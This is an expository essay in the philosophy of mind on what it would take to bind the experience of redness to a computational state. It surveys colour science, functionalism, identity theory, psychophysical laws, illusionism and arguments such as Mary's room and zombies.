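# Binding redness to computational states: what it would require and why some philosophers think it cannot be done

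## What redness, a computational state and a binding are

Redness, in the philosophy of mind, is the quality an experience has when a person with ordinary colour vision looks at something red, such as a ripe strawberry. Philosophers use the term phenomenal property, or quale (plural qualia), for the way something looks, sounds or hurts to whoever is having the experience. One family of theories, which goes back to Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s, holds that mental states are fundamentally computational. On these theories, a state counts as pain or belief because of how it takes a system from inputs to outputs and further states, whatever the system is made of. Applied to colour, this yields the strong claim that there is a set of computational states such that anything in one of them has redness, whether it is a brain, a silicon device or something nobody has built yet.

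Some philosophers think a rule like that could be true and that science might find it. Others think redness goes with the physical make-up of brains, or that no list of computational states could settle how a strawberry looks. Much of the dispute depends on exactly what the claim means.

### The strawberry and the experience of it

A chain of causes runs from a strawberry to the experience of seeing it. The strawberry's surface reflects long-wavelength light, around 650 nanometres in Brent Allsop's (2023) example in *Physicists Don't Yet Understand Color Qualities*. Three types of cone cell in the retina absorb that light to different degrees. *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* gives their absorption peaks as 560, 530 and 425 nanometres. Other cells in the retina and the thalamus respond to differences between the cone types, and their signals go on to the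 visual cortex. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, places the production of colour experience in the higher cortical areas at the end of this route. The chain ends with the experience itself, in which the strawberry looks a certain way to somebody.

In everyday talk "red" covers the surface and the light, and sometimes the whole chain. "Redness" here means only the quality of the experience.

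Allsop argues for distinguishing them by imagining a device between the retina and the optic nerve that turns the signal for red into the signal for green. The strawberry would then look green, although the fruit and the light would be unchanged. Afterimages show something similar without any device. When someone stares at a yellow disc for a while and grey then replaces it, they see a blue-purple disc, even though that patch of the screen is now physically the same grey as its surround.

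Both cases separate the quality from the surface and the light, but not from the brain state, because the brain's activity changes along with the experience. Whether redness is something over and above that activity is disputed, and using the word doesn't assume an answer. It also doesn't rule out a view like the one in *Sensing Qualia* (Skokowski 2022), which treats the senses as physical detectors and looks for colours in the objects they detect instead of inside the head.

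### How colour experiences are ordered

Colour experiences differ in hue (how reddish, yellowish, greenish or bluish they are), saturation (how far they are from grey) and brightness. A pink and a deep red can have the same hue but differ in saturation and brightness. So "redness" covers a family of shades, and anyone who proposes to tie it to a computational state has to say whether that state corresponds to the whole family or to one exact shade.

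Some shades are also more alike than others. Turquoise is closer to green and blue than to red or yellow, and hues arranged by similarity form a closed circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. A quality space is an ordering of this kind, in which every shade has a position and nearby shades look similar. Quality spaces are hard to draw accurately. Matthen's *Unique Hues and Colour Experience* describes how David MacAdam tried in 1944 to make every just-noticeable difference between colours the same length. He had to pinch and fold a flat sheet of paper to do it, and he estimated that the full range of colours would need six dimensions.

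Red and green have a further relation. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, and purple looks both reddish and bluish, but no shade looks both reddish and greenish. The same goes for blue and yellow. This leads to the distinction between unique hues, which don't look like mixtures, and mixed (or binary) hues, which do. Unique red is the red with no trace of yellow or blue. As a hue it still includes some pinks and browns, and to pick out a single colour one must also exclude white and black. The Swedish Natural Colour System, a catalogue that takes the unique hues as basic, puts this in an equation:

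$$w + s + c = 1$$

Here $w$ is whiteness, $s$ is blackness and $c$ is chromaticness, the vividness of the hue. The single colour at the red pole has $w = s = 0$ and $c = 1$, with no yellow or blue in the hue. The equation describes how colours look, not how to mix paint.

Each person is fairly consistent about which sample looks purely green or purely yellow, but people differ surprisingly widely from one another. These judgments also vary with viewing conditions. *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina* reports that small, brief stimuli tend to look greener, so a longer wavelength is needed for pure yellow. Defining redness as the quality people normally have on seeing red things therefore identifies the right region of the quality space, but not an exact point within it.

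The special status of the four unique hues is less certain than philosophers have tended to assume. Arstila points out in *What makes unique hues unique?* that the circle of similarities does not by itself divide hues into simple and compound ones, and that careful observers have disagreed about how to divide them. Goethe gave green the same standing as orange and violet. The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz held that all colour sensations are simple, and the philosopher Franz Brentano insisted, after years of thought, that green looks like a mixture of blue and yellow. The physiologist Ewald Hering proposed the present list of four in 1878.

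The traditional explanation of Hering's list, which Matthen accepts, appeals to opponent cells, which subtract the response of one cone type from that of another. A single signal can therefore go up for one colour or down for its opposite, but can't do both at once. The cells exist, but researchers now dispute whether they explain unique hues. One channel compares the long-wave and middle-wave cones, and the other compares the short-wave cones with those two together. *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* notes that the lights that look purely red or purely blue only roughly match the lights that isolate either channel. Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Neural origins of hue asymmetries*, likewise say that the two channels cannot account for the colours people see, which suggests that the brain transforms the signals later on.

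Afterimages used to count as evidence for the opponent account, since they seem to show each colour's opposite. Witzel measured them for up to 216 starting colours and found that they follow the adaptation of the cones themselves. Hering's opponent pairs were among the worst predictors Witzel tested. This removes a popular argument for the opponent account, but it does not directly test what makes a hue look pure.

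*Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance* (Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues, 2026), a brain-imaging study, bears on that more closely. Ten people rated how much redness, yellowness, greenness or blueness they saw in coloured spirals. In colour-selective areas of the visual cortex, the patterns of activity followed the similarity of the hues, whichever colour people were rating. Patterns resembling Hering's fourfold division appeared in frontal and parietal regions, where they changed with the task. One possible reading is that the division enters when people judge colours, but this is a conference abstract with few participants. Against that reading, the University of Rochester reports that a team there has identified rare cells in the central retina that could explain how people see red, green, blue and yellow, though it concedes that little about these cells is certain.

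Someone who wants to tie redness to a state can rely on the similarities and on the fact that nothing looks reddish-green, but the red–green opponent cells alone don't identify the state.

### States that get their identity from what they do

A lamp with a single push-button is about the simplest machine with computational states. Pressing the button turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on, and the lamp stays that way until the next press.

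| State now | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | press | lamp goes on | 2 |
| 2 | press | lamp goes off | 1 |

State 2 is whatever condition the machine is in when the next press will turn the lamp off and return the machine to state 1. The full definition includes nothing about copper or silicon, and a clerk could follow the table just as well by keeping the number of the current state on a slip of paper and working the lamp by hand. The definition of each state also refers to the other, so neither has an identity outside the table. Skokowski writes the general pattern as F(I, B₁) ⇒ B₂ & O, meaning that an input (I) together with an internal state (B₁) causes a new internal state (B₂) and an output (O).

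Functionalism extends this way of defining states to minds. It holds that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Behaviourism, which dominated psychology in the 1950s, had tried to explain behaviour using only stimulus and response. The identity theory, which U. T. Place proposed in 1956, said that a mental state is a brain state. Functionalists keep the internal state but identify it as a particular mental state by its causal relations. The version associated with David Lewis takes a whole theory of the mind and replaces its mental terms with variables. A creature is then in pain if and only if it has internal states x₁, …, xₙ that are related to inputs, outputs and one another in the way the theory describes, and it is currently in the state whose variable replaced "pain".

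Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the relevant causal role is a computation, so carrying out the right computation is enough to produce the experience. A functionalist can reject this, for instance by holding that some of the relevant causes are chemical and that no computational description captures them.

*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes in full Putnam's 1967 statement, which uses pain as its example and has four parts. First, all organisms that can feel pain are probabilistic automata, which are machines like the lamp except that their tables give the chances of each outcome. Second, every such organism has a certain kind of description, called its functional organisation, and being able to feel pain just is having the right kind of functional organisation. Third, no such organism divides into parts that each have an organisation of that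 kind. Fourth, each organisation of that kind has a set of sensory inputs, and an organism with that organisation is in pain when, and only when, some of its inputs are in the set.

The second part is about being able to feel pain, while the fourth is about being in pain now. A theory of redness needs something like the fourth, because a person who can see red does not experience redness all the time. Under Kleiner's formal version of the second part, for any given experience there is a computation that every system capable of that experience can carry out. On its own, this makes the computation necessary, but most people are interested in the converse claim that running the computation is enough to produce the experience.

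The main argument for moving from brain states to functional states was multiple realizability, the idea that different physical states can realize the same mental state. Skokowski illustrates it with Fred, who has a burning pain. If that pain is identical with the firing of particular neurons in Fred's head, nobody else can have it. An identity theorist can fairly reply that the identity holds between kinds of state, and that the firing of Fred's neurons is only one instance. Putnam's argument from other species is harder to answer. Horses and molluscs seem to feel pain, and perhaps Martians would, but it's doubtful that they all share a kind of brain state with humans.

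The argument is weaker for redness than for pain, though. A mollusc's recoil from injury is some reason to think that it feels pain. A bird picking a ripe berry shows that it can tell the berry from the leaves, but not whether the berry looks the same to the bird as it does to a person.

### The schema

A binding, in the sense that matters here, is a general rule or identity that ties a phenomenal property to a kind of state, whatever system is in that state. For redness it has this form:

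> For every system S and time t, S has redness at t if and only if S is in state C at t.

C may be a single state or a set of states. The form doesn't require C to be computational, so people who bind redness to physical make-up can use the same sentence with a chemical or electrical condition as C.

Suppose, as a simple illustration, that somebody proposed state 2 of the lamp as C. "If and only if" would commit them to two claims. The first is that whatever is in C has redness, so every lamp of this type has redness whenever it is lit. A single lit lamp without redness would refute this. The second is that whatever has redness is in C, which would be false if a creature had redness without being in that state. A proposer who defended only the first claim would have a sufficient condition for redness but no account of what all cases of it have in common.

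Even if both claims held without exception, they would not settle how strong the connection between redness and C is. It could be a coincidence among the systems that happen to exist, a law of nature linking two different things, or an identity, meaning that redness and being in C are the same thing. The schema is worded the same way in all three cases, but an objection that refutes an identity may not refute a law.

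A proposer also has to specify C, and a brain doesn't come with a table of states as the lamp did. One can describe a brain region by region or neuron by neuron, and each description yields a different set of states, so the proposer has to choose one and defend the choice. They also need a rule for when a physical thing is in the state they have chosen. We could easily say that the clerk with the slip of paper follows the lamp's table because the example stipulated it. For an arbitrary physical system, the proposer has to say which physical changes count as presses and which conditions count as state 2.

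Both sides of the "if and only if" can have unclear boundaries. A button can stick halfway, and physical quantities such as voltages drift. Red shades gradually into orange, with no obvious boundary between them. If the state has a sharp boundary and the quality doesn't, or the other way round, the two cannot match exactly.

Even if all of that is settled, one can replace "redness" with "greenness" in the schema and ask what makes the first version true and the second false. The lamp's table gives no reason to prefer either version. Answering this question is separate from explaining why there is any experience at all, and a theory might do one but not the other.

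Finally, the proposal needs a test. Engineers can check from outside whether a lamp is in state 2, but nobody can check in the same way whether it has redness. With other people, we rely on their reports and behavior, both of which the proposed computation may already explain.

### Other things called binding

Vision scientists use "binding" differently, to mean representing which features belong to the same object. Someone who sees a red square and a blue circle has to represent something different from someone who sees a red circle and a blue square, although both see the same colours and shapes. According to the psychologist Anne Treisman's influential theory of feature binding, the visual system first detects colour, orientation and other features independently, and then, with the help of attention, joins them in a representation of a single object.

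*Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*, by Quilty-Dunn, separates several questions about binding. One is the "computational binding problem", which is easily confused with the subject of this report because of its name. It is the problem of identifying which algorithms construct representations of combined features. A complete answer would explain how red gets attached to a square and not to a circle, but not why a state that represents red has the quality of redness. Feature binding would be a problem even for a machine with no experiences.

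The unity of consciousness is a different puzzle, about how qualities come together in one experience, given that they exist. For example, a person at breakfast sees the strawberry, smells the coffee and hears the radio, and these seem to belong to one experience instead of three.

Allsop's phrase "computationally bound" concerns this last problem. He defines consciousness as computationally bound elemental qualities, such as redness and greenness. By "bound" he means that some mechanism in the brain joins them into one experience, much as the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, joins the left and right halves of the visual field. He looks for the source of the qualities themselves in the brain's physical matter. On his view, computation joins redness to everything else a person is aware of, whereas a computational binding of the kind in the schema would make computation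 determine whether there is redness at all.

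## How strong the binding is meant to be: identity, law or illusion

Someone who claims that a system has redness if and only if it is in state C still has to say what makes the claim true. The four main answers differ mostly over cases that nobody has observed.

The most cautious claim is that redness and C are observed to occur together. Brain researchers support such claims fairly directly by recording activity while people report what they see. But a correlation found in human brains implies nothing about an octopus or a silicon device, so it is weaker than the binding most people want.

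A psychophysical law goes further, because it would guarantee redness wherever there is C, including in systems nobody has built yet. David Chalmers, the philosopher best known for this option, thinks that experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge, and that basic laws connect it with physical processes. He compares this to nineteenth-century physics, when Maxwell and others added new basic properties and laws because nobody could explain electromagnetism mechanically. He argues from a thought experiment, in which neurons are gradually replaced, that the law depends on functional organisation and not on material. But the laws of nature could have been different, and then C might have occurred without redness.

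The third answer is identity. J. J. C. Smart took up Place's identity theory in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) and compared it to the discovery that lightning just is an electric discharge. Nobody could have worked that out from the meaning of the word, and Smart thought people would also have to discover the truth about sensations. Functionalists later made the same kind of claim about functional roles. On their view, having redness is just being in C.

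If redness is identical to C, no extra law is needed to connect them, and redness causes whatever C causes, such as a hand reaching for the strawberry. On the law view, it's unclear what redness contributes. Chalmers takes the laws of physics to form a closed system, so physical causes already suffice for the reaching. Smart also found such laws hard to believe in, because he expected basic laws to relate simple things, not to link a sensation to a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons. Chalmers can reply that the link between redness and C follows from simpler laws, but he admits that his own candidate, a law about information, is speculative.

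The last answer is illusionism, which holds that people are disposed to judge that their experiences have redness, but that there is no further quality for the judgment to be about. C would then explain the judgment, and there would be nothing else to bind.

### Porter's argument from missing colour

Mitchell Porter (2012), in *Does functionalism imply dualism?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that functionalists are dualists without noticing it. He had made much of the case in an earlier post, *Consciousness*. It goes like this:

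1. Colours are present in experience, and experiences are part of reality, so a complete theory of reality has to include colours.
2. A description of particles gives their positions, charges and so on, but no colours. A description of a computation gives states and transitions, and no colours either.
3. Someone who says that redness is a certain pattern of neural firing has picked out some particles and attached the word "redness" to them. Nothing in the description has become red.
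4. If this person adds that redness is how the pattern "feels", the feel is a further property that the description left out. That makes the person a property dualist, someone who believes in one kind of stuff with two kinds of property.

One commenter on *Consciousness*, following the AI researcher Gary Drescher, proposed that to experience yellow is to feel one's cognitive architecture label sensory data. Porter could see how a physical description would include the labelling but not the feeling.

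He doesn't recommend dualism himself. He thinks physics needs new basic entities that have the properties of experiences. Separately, he objects that computational states have vague boundaries and experiences don't.

Several people replied with analogies. In the thread under *Consciousness*, a commenter called Alicorn pointed out that a sweater consists of sleeves, buttons and yarn, none of which is a sweater, and that nobody finds this puzzling. Porter answered that anyone can see how to get a certain size and shape by arranging atoms, whereas with redness he couldn't see how to do it even in principle. It was like hoping to reach a negative number by adding positive ones. Another commenter, wnoise, replied half-jokingly with this sum:

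$$s = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + \dots = 1 + 2s$$

The only finite solution is $s = -1$. Under ordinary addition the series grows without limit, but physicists use finite values for some divergent series in serious calculations. So a feeling that certain ingredients could never produce a certain result is only as reliable as one's understanding of the rules for combining them. This weakens Porter's intuition but gives no reason to think that colour does come from particles.

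Two commenters on Porter's 2012 post objected to the first step. One, bryjnar, accused him of confusing an experience of something green with something that is itself green. The other, Automaton, quoted Smart on the same point. Smart had imagined an objector who says that an after-image is yellowy-orange, while a surgeon looking into the brain would see nothing yellowy-orange there. He replied that he was identifying the brain process with the experience of having the after-image, and that this experience isn't yellowy-orange, just as the experience of seeing a green tree can't be green. On his account, we describe the experience by saying that it resembles the one people have when they really see a yellowy-orange patch on a wall.

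Smart's reply removes any need for a coloured object inside the head. But Porter had already said, in the thread under *Consciousness*, that a part of the brain containing redness wouldn't look red to an onlooker. He can restate his question to be about how red looks to the person having the experience, which the description of neurons or computations doesn't mention either.

His argument is weaker where it moves from what a description leaves unmentioned to what the thing described lacks. A chemist can describe H₂O at length without using the word "water", and it's still water. Porter more or less concedes this in the same thread. He imagines, for simplicity, that the whole of a person's visual experience at one moment is a filled disc with a colour at every point, and that hue, saturation and intensity fix each colour. A theorist could then represent the experience as a function

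$$f: D \to \mathbb{R}^3$$

which assigns three numbers to each point of the disc $D$. A physical theory might include something with exactly these states, playing a causal part in the brain, and a student could master the theory without realising that $f$ represents colour experience. If so, then the fact that a description shows no colour to its reader doesn't rule out an identity. Porter's remaining complaint is that the particular states people have proposed have the wrong properties, and he would need to make that good for each proposal.

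Under the 2012 post, a commenter, APMason, asked why this was a problem for functionalism in particular, since anyone who locates consciousness in quantum physics or a soul also has to explain how green arises there. Porter replied that a dualist theory at least contains actual green, because its author put it in. That doesn't seem like much of an advantage, since a functionalist can also put green in by adding to the theory that it is identical to a computational state.

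### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson had given a related worry a sharper form in the 1980s. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and a black-and-white screen she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including every fact about what causes what. One day she walks out and sees a ripe tomato. It seems that she learns something, namely what it is like to see red. If she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson argued, this must be a fact of some other kind. (He later gave the argument up.)

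We can use Mary's story to test a binding. Suppose C is the right state, and Mary knows all its inputs, outputs and transitions and can tell from a brain scan whenever somebody is in it. If redness followed from a complete functional description, she should be able to work out how a tomato will look without leaving her room. Most philosophers think she couldn't, but Daniel Dennett thinks she could, and that people underestimate how much she would know if she really knew everything.

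Defenders of the identity usually accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is a new fact. In the room she could think of redness only by description, for example as the state that tomatoes cause and that leads people to say "red". Outside, she can think of it as *that* quality, by having it or remembering it. Philosophers call this second kind of idea a phenomenal concept. A lost hiker with a perfect map learns something useful when she reaches a bridge and realises "I'm here", even though the map was already complete. Likewise, Mary's thought that seeing red is like *that* may concern a fact she already knew under another description.

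This reply faces an old difficulty. Two concepts of one thing usually pick it out by different features, as when people picked out Venus both as the star that shines in the evening and as the star that shines in the morning. If Mary's new concept also picks out C by a feature, the obvious candidate is the way red looks, and the extra property has returned. Smart said a version of this objection was the one he was least confident of having met. He answered that someone who reports an orange after-image is saying only that something is going on like what goes on when they see an orange, and is leaving open what that something is. Brian Loar later suggested that phenomenal concepts work by direct recognition, without relying on a feature.

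If Loar is right, Mary's surprise is compatible with redness being C. But it isn't evidence that redness is C, because she would be just as surprised if redness and C were two different things connected by a law.

### Functional duplicates without redness

A philosophical zombie is a duplicate of a person that has no experience. Chalmers's zombies match people particle for particle, because he is arguing against the view that experience is physical. Refuting an identity between redness and a computational state C requires only a possible system that is in C and lacks redness, whatever the system is made of.

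Let $C$ stand for "the system is in C" and $R$ for "the system has redness", with $\Box$ for "necessarily" and $\Diamond$ for "possibly". If having redness and being in C are the same thing, then neither can occur without the other:

$$\Box(C \leftrightarrow R)$$

The zombie argument starts from the claim that one can coherently conceive of C without redness. It adds that whatever one can coherently conceive is possible, which gives

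$$\Diamond(C \land \neg R)$$

These two formulas contradict each other, so the identity is false. A psychophysical law can still be true, because it applies only in worlds with our laws of nature. Chalmers can therefore hold that zombies are possible but don't exist.

The usual reply is that zombies are conceivable but impossible. As David Gerard put it in the thread under Porter's 2012 post, someone who says they have conceived of a zombie may only have formed a sentence and not yet found the contradiction in it. People can entertain both an unproved mathematical conjecture and its negation, though one of the two is impossible. Chalmers answers that by "conceivable" he means what would remain conceivable after ideal reflection. He can fairly point out that nobody has found a hidden contradiction, but nobody has carried out ideal reflection on a complete description of C either.

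Identity theorists also appeal to Saul Kripke's work on necessity. People could once conceive of water without H₂O, yet if water is H₂O, there couldn't have been water without it. Kripke didn't think this helped with sensations. People who seemed to imagine water without H₂O were really imagining some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. On his view, no similar explanation works for redness, because a state has redness if and only if it seems like redness to whoever is in it. Defenders of phenomenal concepts answer that they don't need such an explanation. Someone with two unconnected concepts can always imagine one applying without the other, even when both are concepts of the same thing.

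Zombies also pose a problem for their defenders. A perfect functional duplicate of Porter would write Porter's posts, including the claims that colours obviously exist. He accepts something close to this in the thread under *Consciousness*, where he says that an unconscious simulation would claim to be conscious if the original did. But then C is enough to produce the conviction that redness is something more than C, and it becomes doubtful whether redness has anything to do with the same conviction in humans. Porter can reply that experience causes the conviction in human brains, while something else causes it in the simulation. Someone who adds psychophysical laws to a closed physics would find it harder to give this reply.

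### What is left of the explanatory gap

Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" in 1983 for a problem that remains even if redness is identical with a physical or functional state. Someone who knows enough chemistry can work out that a large quantity of H₂O will be liquid at room temperature, boil when heated and put out fires, and there isn't much more to being water than that. The table for C likewise lets one work out what a system will do and say, but nobody knows how to work out from it that tomatoes look red to the system, or that they look any way at all.

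Identity theorists sometimes answer that identities don't need explaining. Nothing explains why Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain, apart from the story of how he got a second name. This is fair, but people still need a reason to *believe* an identity. We have records showing that Clemens was Twain, whereas the case for redness being C would rest on a correlation and the thought that one thing is simpler than two things and a law connecting them. Porter says that correlations from neuroscience leave people free to be identity theorists or property dualists, or to deny that the quality exists. That seems right, because an experiment that convinced an identity theorist that redness is C would convince Chalmers, equally reasonably, that a law connects them.

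One proposal is that phenomenal concepts explain why there *seems* to be a gap. A creature with two unconnected ways of thinking about one state would feel that something was missing between them, even if nothing was. Chalmers has a dilemma for this proposal. If physical facts are enough for having phenomenal concepts, then zombies have them too. But he thinks zombies don't know redness as people do, so the concepts can't explain what people know. If zombies lack phenomenal concepts, then the physical facts don't explain why people have them, and there is a new gap. An identity theorist will reject the assumption that a physical duplicate of a person could differ from that person in what it knows. The argument then depends on whether zombies are possible, which was the original disagreement.

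The replies to the Mary and zombie arguments allow that redness may still be identical to C, but they don't let anyone deduce redness from C. Anyone proposing the identity has to start with humans, who can report what they see, and use judgment to extend the rule to other systems. The lack of a deduction matters most for systems very unlike humans.

### Explaining the judgment instead

Some philosophers think the problem is our idea of redness, and that once it is corrected, what remains will be easier to explain. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, distinguish two ways of correcting it. Both start from Dennett's 1988 claim that nothing has all the properties that believers in qualia consider essential to them. Qualia are supposedly intrinsic (an experience has them in itself, apart from its relations to other things), ineffable, private and immediately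 known. Eliminativists conclude that there are no qualia, while revisionists conclude that qualia exist but that people have been wrong about what they are like.

The difference is like that between hallucination and illusion. Someone who sees a straight stick as bent in water is wrong about its shape but right that there is a stick. Keith Frankish calls the revisionist view weak illusionism. His own view, strong illusionism, denies that there are any phenomenal properties, so Chrisley and Sloman suggest that "hallucinationism" would be a more accurate name for it.

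The choice affects what C has to explain. A strong illusionist needs C to explain why people say and believe that their experiences have an indescribable private quality. A revisionist needs it to explain how there is something it is like to see red and, separately, why this seems intrinsic and private when it isn't.

McDermott (2014), in *The Logic of Qualia*, describes a mechanism that could produce the mistake. In his simplified scheme, the visual system represents a surface's colour with three numbers, which give its lightness, its share of green as against red, and its share of yellow as against blue. A person can form beliefs about their colour judgments but has no access to these numbers. If one patch has the values (87, 0.35, 0.05) and another has (85, 0.30, 0.08), both look purple, but the second looks redder because its share of red is 0.70, against 0.65 for the first. The person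 can tell which is redder but not how they can tell, so they credit each patch with an intrinsic quality and suppose that they are comparing these qualities. On this account, when Mary leaves her room, she acquires fictional beliefs about such qualities that she cannot doubt.

McDermott also thinks that much of seeing happens without any experience. The philosopher William Lycan described a truck driver who stops at a red light while thinking about something else, and assumed that the light must have looked red to him. McDermott points out that a robot car also stops at red lights, after a sensor measures the light, and that the driver may have stopped for the same sort of reason. In his view, experience occurs only when a system attends to its own perceptions and has a model of how they work. He expects that robots with such models would have experiences too.

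Realists, who think that redness exists much as it seems to, object that this leaves out the thing to be explained. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett tells Otto, an imaginary defender of qualia, that there is no private shade of pink in his mind, only a complex of dispositions to react. Porter replies that appearances are real. If there appears to be an apple when there is none, the appearance still exists. He accepts that people can describe their experiences wrongly, but not as wrongly as Dennett's argument requires. Others in the thread thought Porter had misread Dennett, who in their view denies that the colour is private and ineffable but does not deny that it exists.

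One commenter under *Consciousness* compared the luminous black of a painting by Pierre Soulages, the reflective black of a coffee cup, the matte black of a telephone handset and the black behind closed eyelids, and could find no single feeling of black in all of them. This is some evidence that "black", and perhaps "redness" too, names a looser family of experiences than people assume. It doesn't show that any of those blacks had no look, and the descriptions suggest that each had one.

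Another objection is that only a conscious being can have an illusion. Strong illusionists have to answer that "it seems to me that there is redness" reports a judgment, and that a judgment needn't come with any felt quality. Chrisley and Sloman note that revisionists can avoid the problem, because they don't deny that there is something it is like to be the subject.

Revisionists are accused of changing the subject. If "qualia" means private, intrinsic qualities, then someone who describes qualities that are neither is describing something else. Chrisley and Sloman reply with the example of gold. Ancient writers had a false theory of gold but were still talking about gold, because gold caused them to use the word as they did. Likewise, they argue, "qualia" refers to whatever causes and regulates people's talk of qualia. They propose that the causes are states of a virtual machine, which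 is a system of software states such as a running web browser. Such a system is real and has effects, although it does not appear in a description of the individual transistors. Qualia are then properties of these states, though they allow that the states may realise experiences without being strictly identical with them.

This shows how a theorist could revise the idea of redness and still be talking about redness. Whether it works depends on whether the word "redness" gets its reference from the causes of its use, as "gold" does, or from the look itself. A realist will say it comes from the look. If a zombie is possible, its use of the word has the same causes as everyone else's, but the realist thinks the zombie's word refers to nothing.

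### What each option implies about a duplicate

In the table below, a perfect functional duplicate is a system that is in C whenever the original person is, whatever it is made of. Some entries refer to a duplicate without redness. How anyone could establish that such a duplicate exists is a separate problem.

| Option | What its holder should expect of a perfect functional duplicate | What could count against it |
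|---|---|---|
| Correlation | No commitment, if the duplicate is unlike the systems examined so far | An examined system with redness but not C, or C but not redness |
| Psychophysical law linking redness to C | It has redness, though under other laws of nature it might not | An actual duplicate without redness, or actual redness without C |
| Identity with a kind of brain state (Smart) | It lacks redness if it lacks that kind of brain state | Redness in a creature without that kind of brain state |
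| Identity with C | It has redness and could not have lacked it | Anything that counts against the law, or a sound argument that C without redness is even possible |
| Revisionism (Chrisley and Sloman) | It has redness, which is less private and intrinsic than it seems | Evidence that no stable kind of computational state lies behind people's talk of redness, or a good argument that the word refers to the look and not to the cause |
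| Strong illusionism (Frankish) | It judges that it has redness, and is as mistaken as everyone else | Judgments about redness that no account of C can explain, or a good argument that the quality is certain in a way the judgment alone cannot be |

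## Naming the computational state that redness is bound to

Somebody has to specify C, whether redness is identical with it or only linked to it by a law. Philosophers have proposed several kinds of state since the 1960s, often to repair a fault in an earlier proposal. Most of them had pain, belief or perception in general in mind, so their proposals need some adaptation to apply to redness.

### A row in a machine table

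The most direct approach, in the spirit of Putnam's early work, is to write out a table for a whole person, as one can for the lamp, and let C be one of its rows. But a row gives the person's total state at a moment. Suppose a very simple person had just ten independent features, each either on or off, one of which was seeing red. The table would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rows, and the person would be seeing red in 512 of them. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor made this kind of objection in 1972, arguing that a person can be in several mental states at once, whereas a machine is in only one state of its table at a time.

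If C is the whole set of 512 rows, we need to say what those rows have in common. The table doesn't show this, and it would be circular to pick them out as the rows in which the person has redness. It also becomes very hard for two people to share a state, because each row gets its identity from the rest of the table. If one woman's table has extra rows because she is afraid of spiders, strictly speaking she and her neighbour have no states in common.

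### A causal role

Lewis's method of replacing mental terms with variables, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, allows a person to be in many states at once. Here is a toy theory of seeing red:

> Light from a strawberry causes redness. Redness causes the belief that something red is in view. If somebody asks what colour the thing is, this belief causes the answer "red".

Replace the two mental terms with variables, and claim that something satisfies the result. This gives the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

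$$\exists x_1 \exists x_2\,[\,(I \Rightarrow x_1) \land (x_1 \Rightarrow x_2) \land ((x_2 \land Q) \Rightarrow O)\,]$$

$I$ is the input, light from a strawberry reaching the eyes. $Q$ is someone asking about the colour, and $O$ is the output, saying "red". The variable $x_1$ replaces "redness", and $x_2$ replaces "the belief that something red is in view". The arrow $\Rightarrow$ means "causes", $\land$ means "and", and $\exists$ means "there is". The formula means that there are two internal states, of any kind, with these causal relations to each other and to $I$, $Q$ and $O$.

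If $T(x_1, x_2)$ stands for everything inside the square brackets, now applied to a particular system S, we can define redness like this:

$$S \text{ has redness at } t \iff \exists x_1 \exists x_2\,[\,T(x_1, x_2) \land S \text{ is in } x_1 \text{ at } t\,]$$

Although the theory explained redness and belief in terms of each other, the definition isn't circular, because no mental words remain on its right-hand side.

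The definition is only as good as the theory, though. A supermarket machine with a camera, two memory registers and a loudspeaker could satisfy the toy theory. We could exclude the machine by adding clauses, such as that redness is easy to confuse with orange and tends to attract attention, but any clause we add might also exclude some people. Somebody who has never learned a colour word already fails the toy theory's last clause. Lewis allowed states to count if they satisfied most of a theory, but then we need to know which clauses matter for redness.

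### Rapaport's comparison with numbers

The method also leaves open whether redness is the role or whatever state plays it. Lewis preferred the second option, on which pain in humans is a neural state. In *A Role for Qualia* (2022), Rapaport uses the same distinction to address three claims that can't all be true: the mental is functional, qualia are mental, and qualia are not functional.

His model is arithmetic. Peano's axioms describe the natural numbers only by how they follow one another, and different sequences of sets satisfy the axioms equally well. With $\varnothing$ for the empty set, two candidates for the number 3 are:

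$$\{\varnothing, \{\varnothing\}, \{\varnothing, \{\varnothing\}\}\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \{\{\{\varnothing\}\}\}$$

The set on the left has three members and the one on the right has one. The number 1 is $\{\varnothing\}$ in both sequences, but it is a member of 3 only in the left-hand one. Arithmetic works with either sequence. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1965 that 3 is neither set, because any object can play the role of 3 in a suitable sequence.

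Rapaport thinks a functional theory describes only the role of redness, and that something physical fills that role, as Richard Burton filled the role of Hamlet. What fills it could differ between two people or between a person and a robot, and if nothing fills it, the experience is missing.

This would explain why people can describe a colour only by comparing it with others. But it gives up the binding, because being in C would guarantee only that something plays the role of redness, not that it is redness. Mathematicians lose nothing by swapping one set for the other, but a difference in what fills the role of redness might be a difference in how red looks, which is what we wanted C to settle. Rapaport admits that he is content not to know what the number 3 is, but not content to leave qualia like that. Keeping the binding requires identifying redness with the role and denying that what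 fills the role affects how red looks.

### Representing red

Representationalists hold that a tomato looks red to someone because their visual system represents it as red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) gives the example of Bertie, who has a green after-image after a red flash, although nothing in the room or in his brain is green. Representationalists say his experience represents a green blob in the room, and the blob doesn't exist, just as people can worship a god who doesn't exist. This account also avoids putting coloured things inside the head.

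Representing red can't be enough by itself, because Morse code or the word "rouge" on a blackboard can do that. Michael Tye therefore requires the representation to be poised to influence thought and to be nonconceptual, so that a person can see a shade without having a concept of it. Something must also make a brain state represent red and not something else. Tye and Fred Dretske both appeal to tracking, as Berger explains in *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism*. For Tye, a state represents red if, under optimal conditions, the person would be in it when and only when red was present, and because it was present. For Dretske, a state represents red if natural selection gave it the function of indicating red. The computational state C is then a suitably poised visual state that tracks red surfaces.

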